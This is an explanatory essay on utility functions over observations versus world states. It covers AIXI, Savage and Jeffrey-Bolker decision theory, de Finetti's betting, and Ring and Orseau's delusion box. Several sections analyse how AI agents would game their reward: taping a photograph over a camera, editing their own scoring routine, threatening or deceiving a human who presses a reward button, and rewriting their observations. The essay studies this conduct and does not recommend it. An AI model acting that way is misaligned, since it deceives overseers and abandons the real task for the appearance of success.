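# Utility functions over observations and utility functions over the world

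## What does it mean for a utility function to be about observations, or about the world?

In decision theory and in the theory of artificial agents, a utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. An agent that is unsure what its actions will bring about can still rank them. It multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total. That total is the action's expected utility:

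EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) · u(x)

The formula doesn't specify what an outcome x is. It could be what the agent will observe through its senses or instruments, or it could be the future state of the world, whether or not the agent observes it. A gardener who wants a living plant and one who wants to see a green plant will usually behave alike, so the difference between them is easy to overlook.

### The loop, the history and the hidden state

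The usual setting is a loop. At each time step the agent sends an action to its environment and gets an observation back. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes aₜ for the action at step t, oₜ for the observation that follows, and h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) for the history, which is the full record of both up to that step. A utility function in this framework takes a history and returns a number between 0 and 1. The agent looks ahead by a recursion, here slightly simplified:

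v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first line defines the value of reaching the history h as the utility of h, multiplied by a weight w that discounts for how far in the future h lies, plus the value of the best action from there. The second line defines the value of an action as an average over the observations that might come next, each weighted by ρ, the probability the agent assigns to it. Neither line has a term for a state of the environment. The agent's beliefs about the environment enter only through ρ, as predictions of what it will observe.

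Environments do have states, though, and an agent can rarely see them in full. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The online essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a set of observations, the probabilities of each observation given the state, a reward function, and a discount factor that sets the weight of later rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent never receives the state itself, so it keeps a probability distribution over the states and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in.

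If we remove the reward function and the discount factor, what remains describes how an environment works but not what is good in it. An agent's world model is its own description of this kind, representing the hidden states and how they produce its observations. Some quantities in the model are latent variables, which the agent infers rather than observes. For example, an agent that receives pixels from a camera has to infer the health of the plant in the picture. Agents with quite different goals can use the same world model.

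### Reward signals and AIXI

In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number, the reward, as part of its observation at each step, and its designers build it to maximise that number over time. Hibbard writes the observation as a pair, (ôₜ, rₜ), where rₜ is the reward, and the utility of a history is then its latest reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) quotes Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal.

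A good deal hangs on the word "received". Designers may well compute the number from the state of the environment, and *What is ambitious value learning?* notes that rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on states. But for an agent that maximises the signal, what counts is the number that reaches it. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, imagines a man called Bob who presses a button whenever the agent does something he likes. A sufficiently clever agent will work out that it can also threaten Bob, deceive him, or find somebody else to press the button. (This is a claim about agents whose goal is the signal. A system that came out of training with rewards may have acquired some other goal, or nothing that deserves the name.)

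The standard ideal agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected sum of rewards from the present step up to a fixed horizon, assuming it will keep choosing this way. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is not part of the game. They call such agents "dualistic". AIXI also shows that an agent can have beliefs about the world without having goals about it. The programs it considers are hypotheses about its environment, but it maximises only the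 reward in its own input.

### Three domains

The domain of a utility function is the set of things to which it assigns numbers. Three domains matter here.

An observation-only utility, u(o), depends only on the agent's observations. Reward maximisation is a special case, since the reward is part of the observation. Another is the "goal-seeking agent" that Hibbard takes from Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. Its utility is 1 at the step when its observations satisfy some goal condition and 0 at every other step. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* adds the examples of a game-playing agent that values seeing a high score and people who would enter the "experience machine", a hypothetical device that supplies any experiences one likes.

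A history-based utility, u(h), depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. Observation-only utilities are the special case that ignores the actions. The "knowledge-seeking agent", another of Orseau and Ring's designs, has the utility −ρ(h), so it prefers histories that it had thought improbable. That preference depends on what the agent did as well as what it saw. Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole sequences of actions and perceptions. Such a function can still represent AIXI's original goal, because the sum of the rewards in a sequence is itself a function of that sequence. But somebody has to specify the function in advance, which Heinisch concedes is "the really hard question". Wyeth and Hutter have since worked out the mathematics of such a generalised AIXI.

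A world-based utility, U(s), assigns numbers to states of the environment, whether or not the agent ever observes them. A common example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It may know the universe only through a computer monitor, but its utility is the total number of paperclips, including those not shown on the screen. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He believes they are in the kitchen, and since he cannot hear them, he supposes that they are resting and reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he assesses it using his mental model because he has no observation of them.

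An agent with a world-based utility cannot observe the world's state s directly, so it averages U(s) over the states its world model allows, weighted by their probability given the history. *The Pointers Problem* describes an idealised human's utility in a similar way, as a function of latent variables in the human's world model. Since the probabilities depend on the history, one can also write the average as a function of the history. How much of the distinction between the two kinds of utility function remains when utility is written this way is a separate question.

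A utility function can also be about an agent's actions or its inner state. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a "twitch-bot" that cares only about twitching and a "meditation bot" that cares only about its own inner state. The essay also points out that in many toy problems each state produces a different observation. In those problems, we can describe the same agent as valuing states or as valuing observations, and its behaviour cannot show which description is right.

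### A plant and a camera

In this invented example, an agent tends a plant that it sees through a camera. Unless the lens is covered, the camera shows green exactly when the plant is alive. The agent can either water the plant or tape a photograph of a green plant over the lens. If it waters the plant, the plant lives with probability 0.8. If it uses the photograph, the camera is certain to show green, but the plant gets no water and lives with probability 0.3.

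Let the observation-only utility be 1 if the camera shows green and 0 if it does not. Watering then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the photograph has an expected utility of 1.0, so an agent with this utility function chooses the photograph. Let the world-based utility be 1 if the plant is alive and 0 if it is dead. Watering again has an expected utility of 0.8, but the photograph has only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so an agent with this function waters the plant.

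Neither agent is mistaken about the facts. They can share one world model and agree that the plant behind the photograph will probably die, but the observation-only agent's utility function gives it no reason to act on that. Making this agent better at prediction would not help the plant, since it would only become more certain that the tape works.

A history-based utility could be high or low for histories that include the taping. The taping is an action in the record, so a designer who anticipated it could assign 0 to every history that contains it. But the designer would also have to anticipate other tricks, such as green paint or a looped video feed.

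### Which function does the judging

How an agent uses its utility function to compare plans is a separate issue from what the function is about, though the two are easily confused. The agent can evaluate the predicted outcome of each plan with the utility function it has now, which is called current-function evaluation. Or it can predict the score it will later receive and choose the plan with the highest predicted score. The two methods disagree when a plan would interfere with the scoring. This is a real possibility for a physical machine. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators will in principle be able to change its own source code.

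Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with a box that gives rewards based on what is happening around it. An agent that wants the box's output to be high has a reason to break into it. Another agent might instead feed the expected outcomes of its plans into the box and use the resulting scores to choose between them. The box would then evaluate the plan to break in before any tampering, so it would give the plan no credit for the inflated scores that would follow.

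The plant example can show that the two issues are independent. In a third plan, the agent leaves the plant dry and the camera alone, and edits its own scoring routine to always output 1. The plant lives with probability 0.3, and the camera reports its condition accurately. We also assume that a world-based scoring routine works from the agent's world model, which includes the tape.

| Plan | Observation-only, present function | World-based, present function | Observation-only, later score | World-based, later score |
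|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tape up the photograph | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Edit the scoring routine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The photograph ranks first, or ties for first, for every agent whose utility function depends only on observations. Editing the routine ranks first, or ties for first, for every agent that chooses by its later score. Only one of the four agents waters the plant. Its utility function is about the world, and it evaluates outcomes with its current utility function.

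Heinisch's post shows that agents whose utility functions have the same domain can evaluate the future in more than two ways. Its three agents all have utility functions over histories and know that those functions may change. Agent 1 judges the whole future by its present function, Agent 2 judges each future step by the function it will have at that step, and Agent 3 judges everything by the function it will have at the end. Heinisch then offers them Orseau and Ring's "Simpleton Gambit", in which an agent gets maximal utility from now on but becomes a simpleton that repeats one default action forever. Agent 3 accepts. Agent 2 accepts if it loses less by its present function than it stands to gain from perfect scores later.

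Agent 1 looks safest here, but Heinisch faulted it for making plans that depend on its later self, which will have a different utility function and will predictably not carry them out. A commenter on Heinisch's post suggested that the agent predict its later actions using the function it will have then, while still judging the results by its present one. This seems the right way to understand current-function evaluation, which doesn't require the agent to assume that its goals will never change.

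The term "observation-utility maximizer" describes how an agent evaluates plans, although it sounds like a description of the utility function's domain. Demski and Garrabrant, who credit the idea to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), use the term for an agent that evaluates plans with its current utility function. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) likewise defines observation-utility agents as those that assess plans with the current utility function and do not try to predict its later output. The same post then describes an agent that has learned from examples to recognise successful bridge-building on camera. Even if it is an observation-utility agent, it has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of the camera, because its current utility function gives the video a high score without being corrupted.

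### Where the choice of domain matters

A utility function over observations alone would be enough if observations revealed everything the agent's designers cared about and nobody could tamper with those observations. It fails in three kinds of situations, which call for different remedies.

In one case, as in the photograph example, appearances can be altered. The general version is Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses.

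The agent may also never observe an outcome, even when nothing deceives it. Suppose a second plant is behind the shed, out of the camera's view, and has the same chance of living as the first, 0.8 if watered and 0.3 if not. Suppose also that watering both lowers the visible plant's chance from 0.8 to 0.79. A world-based utility that gives one point for each living plant scores watering both at 0.79 + 0.8 = 1.59, and watering only the visible one at 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. The observation-only utility scores them 0.79 and 0.8, so the agent waters only the visible plant. This utility gives the hidden plant no weight, so even the smallest drop in the visible plant's chance is enough for the agent to leave the hidden one unwatered.

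Finally, the agent may stop observing before the outcome arrives. Suppose its owner will switch it off on Friday, and on Thursday it could lay a drip line that would keep the plant alive all summer. An observation-only utility doesn't count anything the drip line does after Friday, just as AIXI counts no reward beyond its horizon. A utility function over histories has a similar problem. Wyeth and Hutter note that some of the hypotheses in AIXI's beliefs predict only a finite stretch of history, which some researchers interpret as a chance of death. On that reading, whoever gives AIXI a more general utility function has to assign a value to histories that end early. That value can be any number, including one based on a forecast of the summer, but it can depend only on what the agent did and saw up to Friday, whereas a world-based utility can depend on whether the plant is alive in August.

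## What does decision theory say about valuing what one will never observe?

Whether a rational agent can have preferences about things it will never observe depends partly on what a theory of rational choice attaches utility to. Leonard Savage, in a theory first published in 1954, attached it to the consequences of acts, while Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker attached it to propositions in the 1960s. Neither requires the agent to find out what happened.

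### Savage's consequences

Savage (1972) defines a state as a description of the world that omits nothing relevant, and a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function from states to consequences. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, we can represent her as assigning a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence, and as preferring the act with the higher expected utility.

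Savage's example is an omelette. A cook has already broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. If she throws it away, Savage lists the consequence as a five-egg omelette if the egg was rotten, and a five-egg omelette "and one good egg destroyed" if it was good. She won't find out which occurred, because she never opened the egg, but the two are separate entries in Savage's table and she can give them different utilities.

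Savage's consequences can include distant outcomes, despite the phrase "happen to the person". He suggests that we could call consequences "states of the person", but his list of what they might involve includes the well-being of others and the will of God. His states of the world range just as widely, and one example is the noon temperature at the site of Chicago on every day from the year 1 to the year 4000. Observation matters in his theory because a person may put off a decision until she has learned something relevant, but a consequence can have utility without being observed.

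Savage wanted decisions between acts to determine what somebody prefers, at least in principle, and he distrusted answers to introspective questions. This strict test makes preferences about unobserved outcomes look more suspect than his definitions do.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

In Savage's theory, the value of a consequence is supposed not to depend on what the person believes about probabilities. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, doubts that anything in ordinary life meets this condition. One of Savage's examples is a refreshing swim with friends. But the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks that is.

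Jeffrey and Bolker's theory does without final outcomes. Probability and utility (Jeffrey's word is "desirability") both attach to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". If two propositions A and B cannot both be true, and at least one has a probability above zero, the desirability of "A or B" is

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This is an average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely each proposition is given that one of them is true. *Utility*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, has an exercise about someone who wants to win the lottery so that she can travel the world. Winning and travelling has a desirability of 10, winning and staying at home has 0, and she is 90% confident that she would travel if she won. Suppose that her chance of winning is one in a thousand. The two ways of winning then have probabilities of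 0.0009 and 0.0001, and the desirability of winning is

(0.0009 × 10 + 0.0001 × 0) / 0.001 = 9

Without the division by 0.001 the answer would be 0.009, and every improbable piece of good fortune would count as hardly worth wanting.

The formula works the same way for outcomes the agent will never see. If the plant behind the shed has a desirability of 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies, then "I water the plant" has a desirability of 0.8, the plant's chance of surviving if watered. The agent needs a probability that the plant will survive, but it never has to find out whether it did.

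The averaging formula in Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* lets an agent have preferences about propositions it could never learn are true, such as "the plant lives and I never hear about it". The book has a section called "Preference between News Items", and a common, natural way to explain desirability is that a proposition is desirable to the extent that one would welcome the news that it is true. But nobody can receive the news that the plant proposition is true, because receiving it would make the proposition false. It therefore seems better to treat the news test as a guide to desirability than as a definition of it.

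Bolker's version of the theory also assumes that every possible proposition can be divided further, as the swim divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without. No proposition therefore describes a world completely, so an agent of this sort never evaluates an entire world. This can be an advantage, as we will see below.

### Bets that nobody can settle

The main objection to preferences about the unobservable comes from probability theory. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability, measured people's degrees of belief by the prices at which they would trade bets. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) describes his betting game. A bookmaker names a price p, between 0 and 1, for a sentence. A gambler then picks a stake S and a side. Betting on the sentence costs Sp and returns S if the sentence is true, and betting against it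 reverses the payments. De Finetti proved that the bookmaker can avoid a guaranteed loss only if the prices obey the laws of probability.

A bet means little unless it is eventually settled, so de Finetti required the parties to fix in advance the circumstances that would verify or disprove the sentence they were betting on. Flaminio and colleagues formalize this by classifying sentences relative to what the players know when they bet. A sentence is a "fact" if they already know whether it is true, an "event" if they don't know but could find out in either case, and "inaccessible" if they can never learn enough to decide it. One of their examples of an inaccessible sentence gives the exact number of raindrops that fell on Russell Square in London last winter.

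They prove that the only coherent price for an inaccessible sentence is 0, because anyone who paid more would get nothing back. The negation of an inaccessible sentence is also inaccessible, so its price is 0 too. But if the sentence says that a certain number of raindrops fell, either it or its negation must be true. The price of 0 therefore reflects the fact that the ticket never pays out, not that the players disbelieve the sentence.

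We can extend this into an objection to preferences. If a person can't bet on whether the hidden plant survives, her supposed degree of belief in its survival has no effect on her betting. To calculate an expected utility, we would multiply that degree of belief by the value she puts on the plant. It then seems that nobody could detect a difference between someone who cared about the plant and someone who didn't, and we might wonder what "preference" refers to.

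De Finetti probably wouldn't have gone this far. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that he was not a behaviourist and saw betting as a way to measure opinions people already had. On this reading, he refused to give probabilities to unverifiable propositions because expectations about them are of no use in managing uncertainty. He also thought verifiability came in degrees, and he accepted some highly theoretical or idealised kinds. The hidden plant would surely meet a relaxed standard of verifiability, since anybody could walk round the shed and look. The objection is much weaker for things this agent will never observe than for things nobody could observe even in principle.

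### What a donation can reveal

A person can act for the sake of an outcome without winning a bet on it. Suppose a woman gives £100 to a clinic in a country she will never visit, and the clinic sends no reports. She will never learn whether anybody recovered, but her choice is observable, and it is a decision between acts, which is what Savage asked for. *Utility* gives a starker example, in which a soldier intentionally chooses a painful death to save her comrades and so will not be there to see them survive.

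A sceptic can reply that the donor gave in order to feel good, and a single donation can't refute this. As *Utility* points out, no pattern of behaviour can by itself violate expected utility theory, because we can always suppose that the person has a basic desire to behave in just that way.

But further choices can make the sceptic's explanation harder to maintain. Suppose a hypnotist offers the donor two options. She can keep her £100 and have a vivid false memory of giving it away, or she can give it away and forget that she did. If she only wants the feeling, she should keep the money. If she gives it away, she loses both the money and the feeling, and gains nothing that she will ever observe. Now suppose she hears, before paying, that the clinic has closed, and she sends the money to another one. This suggests that she wasn't merely attached to giving to the first clinic. The sceptic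 could invent a more elaborate desire to fit these choices, but people can rescue almost any scientific hypothesis in the same way, by changing the background assumptions.

A better version of the objection is that the donation shows that she cares about the patients and thinks the clinic might help them, but not how much she cares or how likely she thinks it is to help. A recovery with a utility of 10 and a probability of 0.8 contributes 8 to the expected utility of her gift, and so does one with a utility of 20 and a probability of 0.4. With an ordinary event, we could separate utility from probability by offering her a bet, but we can't do that here.

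Broome describes how to compare probabilities without bets in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. The method starts with two propositions that the agent values equally and that can't both be true. We join each of them by "or" to a third proposition that the agent values differently and that is incompatible with both. If the agent is indifferent between the two combinations, the original propositions are equally probable.

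For example, suppose the plant behind the shed will flower red, flower white, or die. The agent gives either colour a desirability of 1 and death 0. Its probabilities are 0.2 for red, 0.4 for white and 0.4 for death. Then "red or dead" has a desirability of 0.2/0.6, about 0.33, and "white or dead" has 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The agent prefers "white or dead", so we can infer that it thinks white is more likely than red, even if nobody ever looks at the plant.

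The drawback of this method is that it relies on preferences the agent may have no way to act on. No gardener gets to choose between "red or dead" and "white or dead", so we would have to ask her for her ranking or infer it from other choices. Asking her would produce the sort of introspective evidence that Savage wanted to avoid. So I think the settlement objection shows that preferences about the unobserved are harder to measure than other preferences, but not that they are empty.

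### The experience machine and the stranger on the train

A theory that permits such preferences doesn't give anyone a reason to have them. The best-known philosophical case for valuing more than experience comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined an experience machine whose users would believe that everything they experienced was really happening. He expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that things matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. For instance, we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

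Critics have replied that readers may be attached to the life they already have. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and to choose whether to leave. Some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were really in prison, and others that they were really rich artists. Most of those told they were in prison chose to stay. The other two groups were split fairly evenly, whereas Nozick had expected people generally to refuse life in the machine.

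Dan Weijers tried to remove more of the bias in experiments he published in 2014. One scenario concerned a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither option was the status quo. Support for reality was much lower than in Nozick's original scenario. Weijers concluded that even this less biased version should not count as refuting the view that only mental states matter to well-being.

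These results weaken Nozick's argument as evidence about what makes a life go well more than they weaken the claim that people can prefer something other than experience. Many of De Brigard's students chose to leave the only life they had known for a real one they knew nothing about. Attachment to the status quo can't explain those choices, though curiosity might explain some of them. But decision theory only has to allow for preferences about things other than experience, whether or not most people have them.

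Derek Parfit's example of the stranger on the train, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), helps to separate well-being from preference. You meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you come to want very much for her to recover. You never meet again, and when she is later cured, you never hear of it. Parfit found it implausible that her cure makes your life go better, and he used the case against the theory that whatever fulfils your desires is good for you. He assumed that you did want her to recover and that your desire was fulfilled without your knowledge. *Utility* makes the same distinction by defining utility as a measure of whatever motivates an agent, which may or may not be the agent's own welfare. On this definition, the stranger's recovery can have a high utility for you even if it does you no good.

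### Demski's case against utility over complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski argues against defining utility as a function of the complete state of the universe, which is the obvious next step if unobserved things can have utility. He calls this view "reductive utility" and gives it three tenets: the possible worlds that an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, possible physical configurations of the universe; the agent's preferences are a function from these worlds to numbers; and this function is computable.

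Under the second tenet, an agent can care about things it will never observe. But if the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function has to contain a way of detecting these in an arrangement of quarks. Demski shows that the third tenet excludes some simple preferences, although an agent presumably has to calculate its utilities in order to use them.

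A world can be written as an infinite string of ones and zeros. A utility function is computable if some program, given any world and any margin of error, halts with an answer within that margin. The program reads only finitely many digits before it halts, so it must give the same answer for every world that begins with those digits, and the utilities of these worlds must lie close together. Computable utility functions are therefore continuous in the sense that details far enough along the string can make only a small difference to utility.

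Demski's example is a button. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day you do it, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can represent a world as a sequence of digits, one for each day, with 1 if you press the button that day and 0 if you don't. Suppose a program could compute this utility to within 1. Given endless zeros, it would have to halt with an answer between −11 and −9 after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. But a world in which you first press the button on day 1,001 begins with the same thousand zeros, so the program would give the same answer, when the correct one is 10. So no program can compute this utility to within 1.

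This is also a preference about something nobody can observe. You can see the button being pressed, but you can never observe that it will never be pressed. Flaminio and colleagues discuss a sentence with the same structure, "this computer program will eventually stop". If the players could verify that the program stops but never that it runs forever, the sentence is not a fact, an event or an inaccessible sentence, and Flaminio and colleagues' theory does not define a betting price for it.

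Demski's proposal is to follow Jeffrey and Bolker and assign expected utilities directly to events, with no complete worlds underneath. The agent then needs only a consistent way to revise its expectations as time passes. Suppose that it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 10 × 1/2 − 10 × 1/2 = 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3, and the expected utility falls to about −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6. Each step is easy to calculate, although the utility function over whole worlds is uncomputable. (An agent that saw this would press the button at once, since that is worth 10.)

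Demski did not claim to have solved the underlying problem of procrastination. He prefers a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. If delay brings some real benefit, an agent of this kind could put off pressing forever while still believing that it will press one day, and its beliefs would be coherent at every stage. He later called the contrast in his post "a false dichotomy for illustration" because he had combined two separate points. One can define utility over events without giving up computability.

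### Kosoy's reply

Vanessa Kosoy, another agent theory researcher, reviewed the post and found the argument weak. She agrees that a utility function over the universe's smallest parts runs into problems when the agent's theory of physics changes. But she thinks Jeffrey and Bolker offer only a hint of a solution, because somebody still has to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability. She also thinks a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism can solve the problem while keeping utility functions.

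She is also unpersuaded by the argument from computability. She argues that it is premature to generalise to uncomputable utility functions when researchers don't yet thoroughly understand agents with computable ones. She also argues that Demski's button is easy to handle only because he chose convenient probabilities. In her counterexample, coin flips select a random computer program at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The expected utility is therefore uncomputable too, even when utility is defined over events instead of worlds.

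This is a good counterexample to any general claim that events are easier to evaluate than worlds, but it does not affect the case for preferences about unobserved things. Kosoy objects to uncomputable utilities, and many utilities that depend on hidden facts are computable. For example, a utility that depends only on whether the plant behind the shed is alive on Friday is computable if the description of the world includes the plant.

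### Acts that no one could perform

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, compare Savage with Jeffrey and Bolker on different grounds. They propose two requirements for describing an agent that is part of the physical world. Richness requires the description to cover every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about itself. Austerity requires it to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible.

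They argue that Savage's theory fails both tests. It assigns no probabilities to the agent's own acts, because it treats acts and states as separate kinds of object. It also requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, however absurd. In the omelette example, two states and six consequences give 36 such functions, and the cook can perform only three of them. One of the others produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is rotten and ruins everything if it is good.

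In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, "I will pick up the pen" is a proposition like any other, with a probability and a desirability, and the agent can leave out combinations it believes to be impossible. A commenter objected that Savage's theory could also achieve richness if one stretched the definitions of state, act and consequence. Herrmann and colleagues claim only that Jeffrey and Bolker provide a useful starting point. In the discussion below the post, they also acknowledge a weakness that affects measurement: without further conditions, such as unbounded utility, an agent's preferences don't determine a unique set of probabilities. The comparison of red and white flowers still holds, because the alternative sets of probabilities agree on the ratio between the probabilities of any two propositions that the agent values equally, but comparisons between propositions of unequal value may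 not hold.

Austerity removes only what the agent thinks can't happen, and an outcome can be possible without being observable. It therefore keeps both "the plant behind the shed is alive" and "the camera will show green". The theory doesn't limit how much an agent cares about each, so an agent that cares only about the camera image is as coherent as one that cares only about the plant.

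## Why would an agent that values its observations deceive itself?

An agent can coherently care about nothing except what its camera shows, but this becomes a problem when it can also choose what the camera shows. In their 2011 conference paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave four idealised agents the power to rewrite their own observations and argued that three of them would use it.

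### The delusion box

All four agents are variants of AIXI and choose actions by the recursion described earlier, which adds up the weighted utilities of future histories. Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world that the agent's designers care about, and the delusion box sits between that world and the agent. When the inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

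o = d(oᵉ)

The agent writes d itself. Each of its actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent doesn't know that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has since explored enough to be as confident that the box exists as the argument requires.

In the plant example, the agent had to choose between watering the plant and taping up a photograph, but Ring and Orseau's agents can program the box and act in the world in the same step. They could keep watering the plant behind the false picture, but the picture would look the same if they stopped. "Delusion" is a slightly misleading word for this. The agent wrote the program and knows what it does, so its beliefs can be true even though its observations are false.

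The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Steps that count | What it has the box produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next m steps, equally | A constant reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once | All, each worth half as much as the one before | The shortest sequence that satisfies the goal |
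| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation | The next m steps, equally | Anything it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of its history | Only the step m steps ahead | Nothing, or not for long |

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares the reward-seeking agent to rats in a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner that pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of their brains. A reward-seeking agent that sets its own reward does much the same. The analogy can't be exact for the other agents because they receive no reward signal, but Hibbard thinks the delusion box is a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them.

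### When the reward-seeker prefers the box

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. If it tries to program the box to give a reward of 1, it succeeds with probability P, so its expected reward is at least P. If it doesn't try, it expects r when the box exists. When the box doesn't exist, it can't get more than the maximum of 1. So:

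value with the box ≥ P · 1

value without the box ≤ P · r + (1 − P) · 1

The box is certain to win when P is larger than P · r + 1 − P. Collecting the terms in P gives P · (2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r)

For an agent that averages 0.7 from honest work, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. It is about 0.56 for an agent that averages 0.2, and about 0.95 for one that averages 0.95. The agents that do worst at their real task therefore have the most reason to gamble on the box. But the threshold is below 1 whenever r is below 1, so any agent that doesn't expect perfect rewards will use the box once it becomes sure enough of it.

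This condition is sufficient, but an agent might switch at a much lower P. In the calculation, honest work earns a perfect reward if there is no box, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing. Both assumptions favour honest work. If honest work instead earns 0.7 whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt earns 0.5, then the attempt is worth P + 0.5 · (1 − P), which exceeds 0.7 when P is above 0.4.

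Ring and Orseau compare this behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent can still see and reason as well as before. The reward is only one part of its observation, so the agent can overwrite the reward and leave everything else intact.

### The other three agents

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Suppose its goal would take ten steps to reach in the world, but a sequence of three observations would satisfy its utility function. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so pursuing the goal in the world is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, while the box is worth at least P · 2⁻³. The agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%. The threshold is this low because the agent discounts delay so steeply that finishing seven steps earlier makes success worth 128 times as much.

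For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau rely on a known result that an ideal predictor makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) errors before it settles on an environment with prior probability ρ, because every error rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. Suppose all environments that contain a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰, and the true environment, which is one of them, has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent will make about 10 errors before it believes in the box, but about 100 before it can predict the true environment. It can avoid the remaining 90 or so errors by programming the box to show zeros forever. To do this, it has to replace its whole view of the world, as does the goal-seeker in most cases, while the reward-seeker does not.

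The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. If it programs the box to show digits that look random, its history records both the program and the digits. Every environment with a box would have produced those digits in response to that program, so they eliminate none of these environments, and the probability of the agent's history can't fall below 2⁻¹⁰. By looking at the inner environment, the agent could bring that probability down towards 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It has a reason to keep looking because its utility is history-based. If its utility ignored its own actions, digits it had generated itself might count as a surprise.

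Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. The statement about the knowledge-seeking agent is the most limited. It covers only an idealised version that already knows the true environment, and Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent will not use the box consistently. They expect a version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly.

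Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because only it behaves as its designers intended. This seems too generous. A knowledge-seeker is interested in the real plant, but it might learn more from letting the plant die than from keeping it alive. Avoiding the delusion box therefore isn't enough to make an agent useful or safe.

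### What Dewey's agents repair

In the same year, Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* criticized reinforcement learning on related grounds. A reinforcement learner ranks possible futures only by the rewards they contain. Dewey's alternative agent has a utility function over whole histories and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It judges futures by its current utility function, so it has no incentive to change its score or whatever computes it.

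Hibbard says he does not want to become addicted to methamphetamine because addiction would change his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his wife. He cares about these things now, so he counts their loss as a bad consequence, even though his later self might not mind. Hibbard uses this example to argue for defining utility over a world model. But the example depends largely on his judging the future by his present motives, which an agent with observation-only utility can also do.

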